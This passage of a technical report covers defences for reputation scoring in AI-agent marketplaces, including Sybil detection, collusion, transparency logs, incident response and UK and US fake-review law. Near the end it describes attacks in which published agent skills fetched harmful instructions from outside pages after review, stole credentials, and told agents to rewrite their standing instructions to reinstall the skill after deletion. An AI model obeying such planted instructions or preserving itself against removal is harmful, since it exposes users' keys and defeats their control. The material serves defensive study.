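Yu and colleagues state that SybilLimit assumes much stronger trust than a network built from past transactions provides. On ERC-8004, a wallet can rate an honest agent without that agent's consent. If the operator treats each rating as a two-way link, 200 such ratings create 200 attack edges and cost about 54 cents at Base's median fee. In the SybilRank example, 200 attack edges nearly erased the difference between honest accounts and Sybils.

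The operator should therefore count only links that the honest side chose to make, such as an honest buyer's payment to a seller. This stops an attacker from creating links by buying from honest sellers, but the attacker can still earn links from honest buyers by doing good work at low prices. The operator should therefore also require substantial repeat business before recording a link, as with SumUp.

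If buyers in a payment graph link only to providers, a random walk from a buyer is always at a provider after an odd number of steps. Trust then alternates between buyers and providers instead of spreading across both, and SybilRank's analysis excludes such graphs. Letting each account keep half its trust in every round fixes this.

Sparse data are harder to fix. Methods like SybilLimit first discard accounts with fewer than five links. Alvisi and colleagues found that this step removed over 85% of a network of Wikipedia editors. On ERC-8004, where most rated agents have a single rater, the same step would discard almost every account. Structural detection is more promising on a company's platform with years of repeat orders, where it can rank accounts for inspection.

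### Behavioural signals

An operator can also look for accounts that act as if one person or program controls them. Each sign of such control has an innocent explanation, and attackers can adapt to all of them.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | How an attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal praise | Two firms regularly supply each other | It arranges loops in which A praises B, B praises C and C praises A |
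| A burst of ratings | A buyer submits a month's ratings at once | It spreads the ratings over weeks |
| Repeated scores and tags | Customers use the same rating software with its default settings | It varies the scores and rates some unrelated sellers |
| Common timing | Agents run on the same hourly schedule | It adds random delays |
| Common infrastructure | Customers share a host, exchange, custodian or office connection | It rents separate servers and funds wallets from different sources |

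Attackers can make some adaptations much more easily than others. Adding random delays takes one line of code, but spreading forty ratings over forty days postpones the fraud by more than a month, and separate servers and funding sources cost money for each identity. Simple timing signals are therefore likely to stop working first.

An operator also needs to know how often each signal occurs by chance. Suppose 2,000 sellers each rate ten others at random. Each rating has about a 0.5% chance of being returned, which produces about 50 mutual pairs without any collusion. Real sellers do not choose each other at random, so the number of honest pairs will be higher. A group of eight sellers who nearly all praise each other is better evidence of collusion than a single mutual pair.

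When most ratings are 100, two reviewers both giving ten scores of 100 is weak evidence of collusion. Coincidence is much less likely if they also rated the same ten obscure sellers in the same order. The 80 contract-funded wallets that Xiong and colleagues found on Base stood out because of this kind of repetition.

### How Renren caught its Sybils

Behavioural detection worked well on Renren. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 known Sybils with 1,000 normal users and flagged accounts that met three conditions:

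- Other users accepted fewer than half of the account's friend requests.
- The account sent requests at a rate above 20 per period.
- Very few of its friends were friends with each other.

These rules caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of normal users. A more complex machine-learning classifier did about as well. Renren deployed a version with self-adjusting thresholds in August 2010 and used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

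Attackers can get around such rules, but doing so may expose them to other detection methods. If honest users accept 10% of a Sybil's requests, a Sybil that sends them 100 requests gains ten friends. To reach a 50% acceptance rate, it also needs 80 accepted requests to other Sybils. Those 80 links form the kind of dense cluster that structural methods can find. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend combining several simple checks with a structural method.

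Renren's thresholds would not work for AI agents, because honest agents are automated too. A freight company's agents might legitimately rate 500 sellers in a minute. A burst of ratings is more suspicious if it is unusual for that account or for similar businesses.

### When many agents run on the same model

AI agents can resemble each other because they run on the same language model. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) addresses this in debates where several agents answer one question and a program combines their answers. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so ten copies do not count as ten independent sources. It also compares each agent's current answer with the others, so a good reputation alone is not enough to sway the result.

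The tests of MiniRep used mathematics problems and attacks that included coordinated wrong answers and agents that behaved honestly before attacking. MiniRep was right 62.0% of the time under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions.

Detection is harder in a marketplace, which seldom buys the same job from ten providers and so cannot compare their answers as directly. MiniRep also assumes that the operator knows which model each agent uses. One attack in the test shows the limits of text matching, because the colluding agents argued for the same false conclusion in different words. A language model could just as easily write forty distinct reviews in a marketplace.

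### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network uses both the links between accounts and their behaviour. Each account starts with a list of numbers, such as its age, its number of ratings and its share of perfect scores. In each round, the network combines the account's numbers with a summary of its neighbours' numbers. After two or three rounds, the result reflects the surrounding part of the graph, and the network uses it to estimate how likely the account is to be a Sybil. The network learns how to weight these inputs from accounts that staff have already labelled.

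Such a network can detect combinations of traits that a person would not think to write as a rule. For instance, a group of new accounts that give perfect scores to the same seller may be harmful, even though being new or giving only perfect scores may be harmless on its own.

An attacker can also manipulate its set of neighbours. As a simplified example, suppose a Sybil has ten neighbours with a suspicion score of 0.9 each. If it rates 30 ordinary agents that score 0.1 each, its neighbours' average drops from 0.9 to 0.3. On Base, those 30 ratings would cost about eight cents. Ignoring links that only the suspect created prevents this attack, as it does for SybilRank. The operator can also add examples of such disguises to the training data, though attackers may find others.

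The choice of test data can make a detector look better than it is. If the operator splits labelled accounts at random, members of one Sybil group end up in both the training and the test data, and the network may only be recognising a group it has already seen. A fairer test is to train the network on groups that staff caught before a certain date and measure how many later groups it finds. Even this test covers only Sybils that somebody eventually caught. On an open registry, nobody can confirm most labels, so high accuracy may mean only that the network reproduces the results of an earlier rule, such as grouping wallets by their first funder.

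### Real firms that collude

Proof of unique identity can stop a Sybil attack but not collusion between separate firms. With one vote per principal, forty Sybil ratings raised a provider's score only from 85 to 88.75. If two real firms agree to give the same provider 100, its score rises to (80 + 85 + 90 + 100 + 100) ÷ 5, or 91, which passes the importer's threshold of 90.

Colluding firms also lack many of the usual signs of Sybils. They have their own bank accounts, servers and customers, and their payments to each other may be for real work. The operator can instead compare the ratings they give each other with the ratings they get from outsiders. If five firms give each other an average of 99 while their other customers give them 74, the operator should look into the 25-point gap. It may have an innocent explanation, since firms tend to keep buying from suppliers they like.

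Payments can provide further evidence. If two firms pay each other nearly equal amounts every week, the ratings cost each firm little. The operator can ask what each firm did with the work it bought. A broker and a carrier could show shipping records, but two text-extraction firms that keep processing each other's blank pages would have difficulty explaining why they needed the work.

A seller can also bribe real customers, for instance by refunding anyone who leaves a rating of 100. A refund may show up in the payment records, but a discount on the next order looks like ordinary business. Comparing the ratings of customers who did and did not receive discounts may reveal the bribery.

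Closing the accounts of real firms on this evidence would be harsh. A milder response is to leave the two firms' ratings of each other out of their scores. This has little effect on an honest firm with many other customers, but removes most of what a colluding pair gains.

### How many honest reviewers a detector flags

A detector's usefulness depends on how common Sybils are. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 reviewers are Sybil identities, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of honest reviewers.

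| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| Total | 6,400 | 93,600 | 100,000 |

About 30% of the reviewers the detector flags are honest, even though it flags only 2% of all honest reviewers. If just 1% of 100,000 reviewers were Sybils, the detector would flag 900 Sybils and 1,980 honest reviewers, so more than two thirds of the flagged reviewers would be honest.

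A false-alarm rate of 2% is realistic. Boshmaf and colleagues list detectors for social networks with rates between 0.7% and 3%, and warn that the rates are often higher in practice. The Renren rules had a rate of 0.5% in a test where half the accounts were Sybils, and one in 200 of the accounts they flagged was honest. At the same error rates, about one in eleven flagged accounts would be honest if 5% of all accounts were Sybils, and one in three if 1% were.

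Requiring a second signal helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If an independent second test has the same error rates as the first, 4,050 Sybils and only 38 honest reviewers fail both. But a shared funder and a common schedule are not independent signals if both result from using the same hosting company. In that case, most of the 1,900 honest reviewers who failed the first test could also fail the second.

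An operator can estimate false alarms by investigating a sample of flagged accounts. Complaints are a poor substitute for this sampling. Renren received complaints about roughly 1.5% of the accounts it banned, and Yang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on mistaken bans, but some honest users probably left without complaining. Missed Sybils are harder to count than false alarms, because 1,000 accounts drawn at random from the unflagged group would contain only about five Sybils.

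### Discounting, review and removal

*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues) distinguishes Sybil detection from Sybil tolerance, which limits the effect of fake accounts without having to identify them. An operator can use both and match its response to the strength of the evidence.

**Discounting** is suitable when the only evidence against a reviewer is a single automated flag. If 30% of flagged reviewers are honest, the operator could give each flagged rating 30% of its normal weight. The Sybils' share of the total weight would then fall from 5% to 1.9%, and every honest reviewer would keep some influence. Removing all flagged ratings would reduce the Sybils' share to 0.5%, but it would also discard the ratings of 1,900 honest reviewers.

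These averages don't show the effect on a single provider. Suppose the detector flags 36 of the 40 wallets that praised the second provider, and that provider's owner uses the same 40 wallets to praise a provider with honest ratings of 80, 85 and 90. Removing the flagged wallets still leaves the average at 93.6 because of the four the detector missed. Discounting the flagged wallets instead leaves it at 97.5. The marketplace operator therefore still needs a cap that does not depend on catching each wallet, such as counting all unverified reviewers as one source.

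*False-Name-Proof Recommendations in Social Networks* (Brill, Conitzer and colleagues) studies a way to limit reviewers' weights without flagging anyone. One rule starts a random walk from the buyer and weights each reviewer by the chance that the walk reaches it before any other reviewer. If M adds 1,000 fake reviewers behind its own account, walks that would have reached other reviewers without passing M still reach them, so M and its fakes together get no more weight than M had alone. The proof assumes that M gains no new links to real users and covers one party's fake accounts rather than a group of colluders.

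**Review** suits cases where the flag could change a decision. The operator can calculate each seller's score with and without the flagged ratings, and start with sellers who cross a buyer's threshold only when those ratings count. Tuenti's staff checked 250 to 350 reports an hour. At that rate, one person would need 18 to 26 hours for 6,400 cases. Checking task records and company ownership takes longer. At ten minutes a case, all 6,400 would take about 1,070 hours, while checking only the tenth that affect a decision would take 107.

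**Removal** needs the strongest evidence, such as two independent signals and a reviewer's confirmation, because an honest business removed by mistake can lose its customers. Cao and colleagues argue that false-alarm rates are high enough that a person must inspect accounts before they are suspended. Removal also reveals to the attacker which accounts the operator has found. It is still the right response to a confirmed Sybil group if the owner can appeal.

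On an open registry, the only way to remove a wallet is to ignore its ratings. A relying party or scoring service usually cannot question the owner first, so discounting the ratings is the safer default. A company can investigate before acting, and can hold a suspicious seller's large orders for a day or two in the meantime.

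## Operating the system: logs, monitoring, disputes and incidents

An operator that discounts ratings or closes accounts also decides which sellers get paid. Anyone who steals an administrator's login can do the same without forging any ratings. The service that calculates scores therefore needs as much protection as a payment system. The operator's four main duties, in order, are to restrict who can change anything that affects a score, keep every version of the scoring code, keep a history that nobody can rewrite, and let outsiders recalculate any score.

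### Who can change a score

ENISA recommends protecting reputation data against unauthorised changes in storage and in transit. It also recommends extra protection for highly rated participants, because attackers gain the most by taking over their accounts. An operator can start by listing everything that affects a score and deciding who may change each item. ClawHub's developers missed one such item when they left the function that raised download counts publicly accessible.

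| What affects a score | Who may change it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Attestations | Issuers, each with its own key | A daily limit for each issuer |
| Flags and suspensions | Investigators | A written reason and a right of appeal |
| Weights and scoring code | Developers | A second developer's approval and a simulated attack before release |
| Trusted seeds | Two named managers together | A day's delay before a new seed takes effect |
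| Past records | Nobody | Corrections go in as new entries |

Removing a seed should take effect immediately, because a stolen seed can do damage every hour it stays active. Removal should still require both managers' approval, or one bribed manager could remove an honest seed and ruin the scores of sellers who depend on it.

### Recalculating a score

A change to the scoring code can push a seller below a buyer's threshold even if nobody has left a new rating. The operator should keep every version of the code it releases. It should publish each score with the code version, the seed list, the number of records used and the time of calculation. The time matters because a rule that ignores ratings older than 90 days can give different results on different days.

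Suppose a provider's score falls from 92 to 88 in the week of a new release of the scoring code. The importer runs the old code on the new ratings and gets 91. The new ratings therefore account for one point of the fall, and the new code for the other three.

On a public blockchain, anyone can recalculate the scores if the service publishes its code, weights and seeds. A company that uses bank details or private orders cannot publish all its data, but it can let an outside auditor recalculate a random sample of scores. If the company had tampered with 2% of its scores, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. The sample would probably miss a single altered score, so sellers should also be able to ask the auditor to check their own scores.

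### How a transparency log works

Recalculation proves little if the operator can quietly edit the records first. Website security had a similar problem. A browser trusts a website's key because a company called a certificate authority has signed a statement that the key belongs to that site. In 2011, attackers broke into one of these companies and issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

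The same design works for ratings. It relies on hashes, or digital fingerprints:

1. The operator calculates a hash of each rating.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash remains, called the root.
3. It signs the root together with the number of ratings and the time.

This structure is called a hash tree. Changing any rating changes the root, so the signature commits the operator to the whole list.

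**Proof that a record is included.** Suppose the log holds eight ratings, A to H, and the importer wants to confirm that C is among them. The operator sends the hashes for D, the pair AB and the group EFGH. The importer hashes C, combines the result with these three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. The number of hashes needed grows very slowly with the size of the log. For the 912,753 ratings that ASPERN counted in early December, a proof would need at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

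**Proof that the log has only grown.** Suppose the importer saved the root when the log held only A to D. The operator now sends the hash for EFGH. If combining it with the saved root gives the new root, the first four ratings are unchanged and in the same order. Most log sizes need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

**Comparison between observers.** A dishonest operator could show a customer a log that includes their complaint about a favoured seller, and show everyone else a log without it. Each log would pass both kinds of proof. To catch this, observers have to compare the signed roots they received. Two different roots for the same number of ratings prove that the operator showed different histories. If the logs have different lengths, the observers can ask for proof that the longer one extends the shorter, which the operator cannot produce.

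Somebody has to make these comparisons regularly. A marketplace could send each new root to several independent organisations, such as a trade association and a rival marketplace, and buyers could accept only roots that most of these organisations have signed.

An operator might also leave a complaint out of the log. Certificate Transparency logs respond to each submission with a signed promise to include it within a set time. A customer who holds such a promise can prove that the operator broke it, but the operator can prevent this by ignoring the submission and never issuing a promise.

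### What a log cannot do

A log preserves false ratings as well as true ones. If the owner of forty wallets submits forty ratings of 100, the log is proof that all forty arrived, when they arrived, and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't determine which ones should count. A store that never deletes anything also needs limits on what each issuer can add, as the flood of signatures on OpenPGP certificates showed.

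Permanent records can conflict with a duty to delete fake or private material. One solution is to log only a hash of each rating and keep the text elsewhere, so the operator can delete the text and log the reason. The hash should cover a long random number as well as the rating. Otherwise, anyone could discover a whole-number score from 0 to 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities and finding the match.

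A public blockchain already provides most of these protections for feedback submitted to ERC-8004. But the websites that calculate scores usually keep their weights, seeds and lists of suspected Sybils on their own servers, so a transparency log would be most useful for that data.

### Attacking a copy of the graph

A log shows what happened, but the operator also needs to know what an attacker could do next. The safest way to find out is to attack a copy of the graph:

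1. Choose a seller and a target, such as raising a provider from 84 to the importer's threshold of 90.
2. List the available moves and their prices, including new accounts, forged ratings, purchases from outside providers and bribes.
3. Have a program try combinations of moves, starting with the cheapest, and recalculate the score after each one.
4. Record the cost of the first combination that reaches the target.

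The program can't try every combination in a large graph, so it may miss a cheaper attack. Its result is therefore an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, but it is still useful for comparing versions of the code. If the cheapest known attack costs $180 under the current version and $6 under the next one, the developers should find out why before release. The cause might be a new bonus for recent activity that also rewards ratings from accounts opened that morning.

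Tests on a live marketplace can reach real users. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 test in which Air Security researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents by publishing a skill and advertising it on Instagram.

### Planted accounts

The operator can test how well it detects attacks by planting accounts. Staff might create 40 reviewers that behave like a Sybil group, without telling the people who run the detector. If the detector finds 30 of them, its true detection rate for that kind of attack is probably between about 60% and 87%. This measures missed Sybils directly, but only for attacks the staff thought to imitate. The planted ratings must stay out of the scores customers see. In the UK, publishing them could also break the law on fake reviews.

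A decoy seller has a listing but no customers and no advertising, so few honest buyers would have a reason to rate it. A Sybil group that rates random sellers to look normal may eventually rate the decoy. A single rating of the decoy justifies a closer look at the account that left it, but that account might belong to a monitoring service that rates every listing.

### Setting alerts

The operator should set alerts for sudden changes in scores and base the limits on how many false alarms its staff can handle. Suppose 10,000 honest sellers each receive an average of four ratings a day, at random times. An alert at 12 ratings in a day would go off for about nine of them daily. An alert at 15 would go off about once every five days. Real ratings arrive in bursts, so there would be more false alarms than this, and the operator should check the limits against past data.

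Alerts should also cover changes in the links, such as a closed group's first endorsement from a respected buyer, which can give the group standing under EigenTrust. The operator should also review any seller that crosses a common threshold mainly because of new accounts, and any change to the seed list that did not go through the normal approval process.

An attacker can change what a skill does without changing its ratings or listing. The files in Air Security's skill contained nothing malicious, but they directed agents to an outside web page. The researchers put harmful instructions on that page after the skill had passed review, and no security scanner found a problem. According to Li and colleagues, about one in eight of 142,836 published skills relied on outside instructions that nobody had reason to trust. A marketplace can fetch such pages regularly and raise an alert when they change,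 but a hostile server could send the marketplace a harmless version. Ratings should also record which version of an agent or skill the reviewer used, so that a new version does not automatically inherit them.

### How much of the scoring rule to publish

ENISA recommends publishing the scoring rule so that as many researchers as possible can look for weaknesses. A published rule also lets sellers see why their scores changed. But attackers can use the rule to plan attacks with less effort, which is the argument for keeping it secret. For example, altering a skill's wording to raise its search rank worked much less well when the attacker could not query the registry's embedding model.

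Secrecy is a weak defence for the main formula, because former employees know it and attackers can often work it out by adding a few ratings and watching the score change. The operator can reasonably publish the formula, the weights and the types of evidence that count, while keeping the exact alert limits and the identities of planted accounts private. An outside auditor should see both the public and the private information. The operator can also run the simulated attack twice, once with full knowledge of the formula and once without. If full knowledge cuts the attack cost from $5,000 to $5, the formula needs fixing, whether or not the operator publishes it.

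The law may set a minimum for disclosure. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, gives the example of an agent that recommends deals to consumers. It advises the business to disclose how it ranks results and any links it has with suppliers.

### When a trusted issuer's key is stolen

Suppose a validator checks the work of text-extraction providers, and many buyers accept its attestations. On 10 March, it discovers attestations that it never signed. It had last confirmed on 1 March that nobody else had its key.

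The marketplace immediately stops accepting anything signed with the stolen key, including revocations of earlier attestations. The validator then proves its identity without using that key, for example through a call to a phone number the marketplace already has, and registers a new key.

The marketplace marks the affected period, which runs from 1 March, when the validator last knew the key was safe, to the moment of the freeze. It uses the time each attestation entered the log, so one that arrived on 4 March is suspect even if it is dated 20 February. Suppose the log contains 240 attestations from this period, and the validator's job records match 180 of them.

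The marketplace first calculates every score without any of the 240 attestations, and 31 providers fall below 90. After it restores the 180 confirmed attestations and any honest ones the thief revoked, nine providers are still below 90. It should recalculate the whole graph, because a provider whose score rose from a false attestation may have raised other providers' scores in turn. Scores can also rise if the thief used the key to post false negative attestations about competitors.

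**Notifying relying parties.** The marketplace first contacts buyers with open orders, then everyone else who fetched an affected score. The notice should identify the stolen key, the affected period and the providers whose scores changed. An importer that has received invoice data from one of the nine providers should confirm any new bank account number by phone before paying.

Any of the nine providers may be honest, because a thief may endorse strangers to hide an accomplice. Each provider should be able to see which attestations the marketplace excluded and appeal with other evidence, such as a task record that the customer signed. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal. If the evidence is unclear, the validator can test the provider again.

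To restore honest providers, the validator re-signs the confirmed attestations with its new key, and the marketplace keeps their original dates. Otherwise a provider with a two-year record might look like a newcomer. The marketplace then notifies buyers a second time, since some may have blocked providers that it has now cleared.

During the investigation, the marketplace should label the affected scores as under review, so that buyers do not take a lower score as proof of misconduct. The CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025) similarly advises publishers to explain such labels on suspicious reviews and to consider keeping those reviews out of overall ratings until they reach a decision. It also advises them to decide in advance what evidence they will need and how long the parties will have to provide it.

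Nobody can freeze a key on an open registry, so a thief can keep submitting feedback from a stolen wallet, and each scoring service and buyer has to decide separately to ignore that feedback. Reid and colleagues make the same point about agent systems in general, where the available controls depend more on collective action when there is less shared authority.

### Removed skills that stay installed

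Correcting the central record does not correct every copy. A malicious skill spread via the public catalogue skills.sh throughout July 2026. The hosting platforms removed its listings and repositories within 12 hours of a report from the security company Zenity Labs. Li and colleagues note that copies still remained in other repositories, in catalogues that had copied the listing and on the computers of people who had installed it. The attackers had also placed the same installation instructions in seven locations.

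When a marketplace withdraws a skill, the skill format has no way to notify installed copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users still had to remove the skills by hand. Manual removal may not be enough. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill from the same investigation that told the agent to change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Users therefore need to check the agent's memory and settings, and replace any passwords or keys the skill could have read.

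Buyers' saved copies of scores and attestations can become outdated. If the importer's agent stored a provider's score of 95 in February, the March recalculation has no effect until the agent requests the score again. The marketplace can sign each score with an expiry time of, say, one hour, and buyers can program their agents to reject expired scores. A withdrawn score would then remain usable for at most an hour, but agents would have to stop buying if the scoring server were down for longer than that. A daily expiry is probably adequate for two-cent purchases, while an agent should fetch a fresh score before a large order.

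### What the law requires of platforms

British law requires platforms to act against fake reviews. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* bans submitting or commissioning them. It also requires businesses that publish reviews, or ratings based on reviews, to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The ban took effect in April 2025. Under the CMA's guidance, a publisher should:

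- publish a policy that prohibits fake reviews
- assess the risk of fake reviews appearing
- look for suspicious patterns, such as sudden spikes or groups of reviewers who rate the same businesses
- investigate suspicious reviews
- remove fakes, correct the ratings they affected and penalise those responsible
- check regularly whether these measures work

Publishers must also avoid suppressing genuine complaints, so a detector that removes too many honest reviews can create a legal problem as well as a technical one. If a product changes in a way that matters to customers, keeping its old reviews may be misleading. The same could apply to an agent with a new owner or model.

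In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five companies. The law firm TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026) describes them as the first formal fake-review cases under the Act. According to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*, one case concerns one-star reviews, moderated by the review company Feefo, that allegedly did not count towards ratings on the car sales site Autotrader. Another concerns whether the delivery platform Just Eat's rating system inflated some scores. Fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover. All five investigations were still open on 14 October, when Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) promised an update in the coming months.

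American law requires less of platforms. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned writing, buying and selling fake reviews since October 2024, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But the FTC says a business that merely hosts reviews is not liable under the rule for fakes it did not write or buy. The business also has no duty to investigate them, even if it asks customers for reviews or combines reviews into a score, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Staff Publishes Guidance on the Consumer Reviews and Testimonials Rule*.

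Enforcement began with warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes the first two cases. In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement for children, over allegations that included fake reviews by employees. On 11 May, the US Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had posted five-star reviews of repair businesses that did not exist.

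### Ratings written by agents

None of these British or American cases concerns ratings written by AI agents, but both laws probably cover an agent that poses as a human customer. The CMA's examples of illegal conduct include buying reviews that appear to be by individual consumers but come from bots. The American definition, in CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, includes reviews by a "purported consumer". In the UK, the CMA holds businesses responsible for their agents' actions, just as it does for their employees' actions.

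It is less clear how either law treats a rating that an agent openly submits under its own name. The UK Act also applies to reviews not written by consumers, but a review is fake if it falsely claims to reflect "a person's genuine experience", so a court would have to decide whether an agent's purchase counts as its owner's experience. The American rule covers only reviews by consumers or supposed consumers, so it seems less likely to cover a review by an agent that identifies itself as an agent. The CMA (2026) confirmed in November that consumer law applies to personal AI agents such as Meta's Muse, but did not address the ratings they might write.

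Both laws also protect consumers rather than businesses. They may therefore not cover the importer's purchases from text-extraction providers, even if a provider buys forty fake ratings. General fraud law could still apply. A marketplace that also serves consumers' agents is more likely to have duties under the British Act, as is a website that shows consumers scores calculated from blockchain records.
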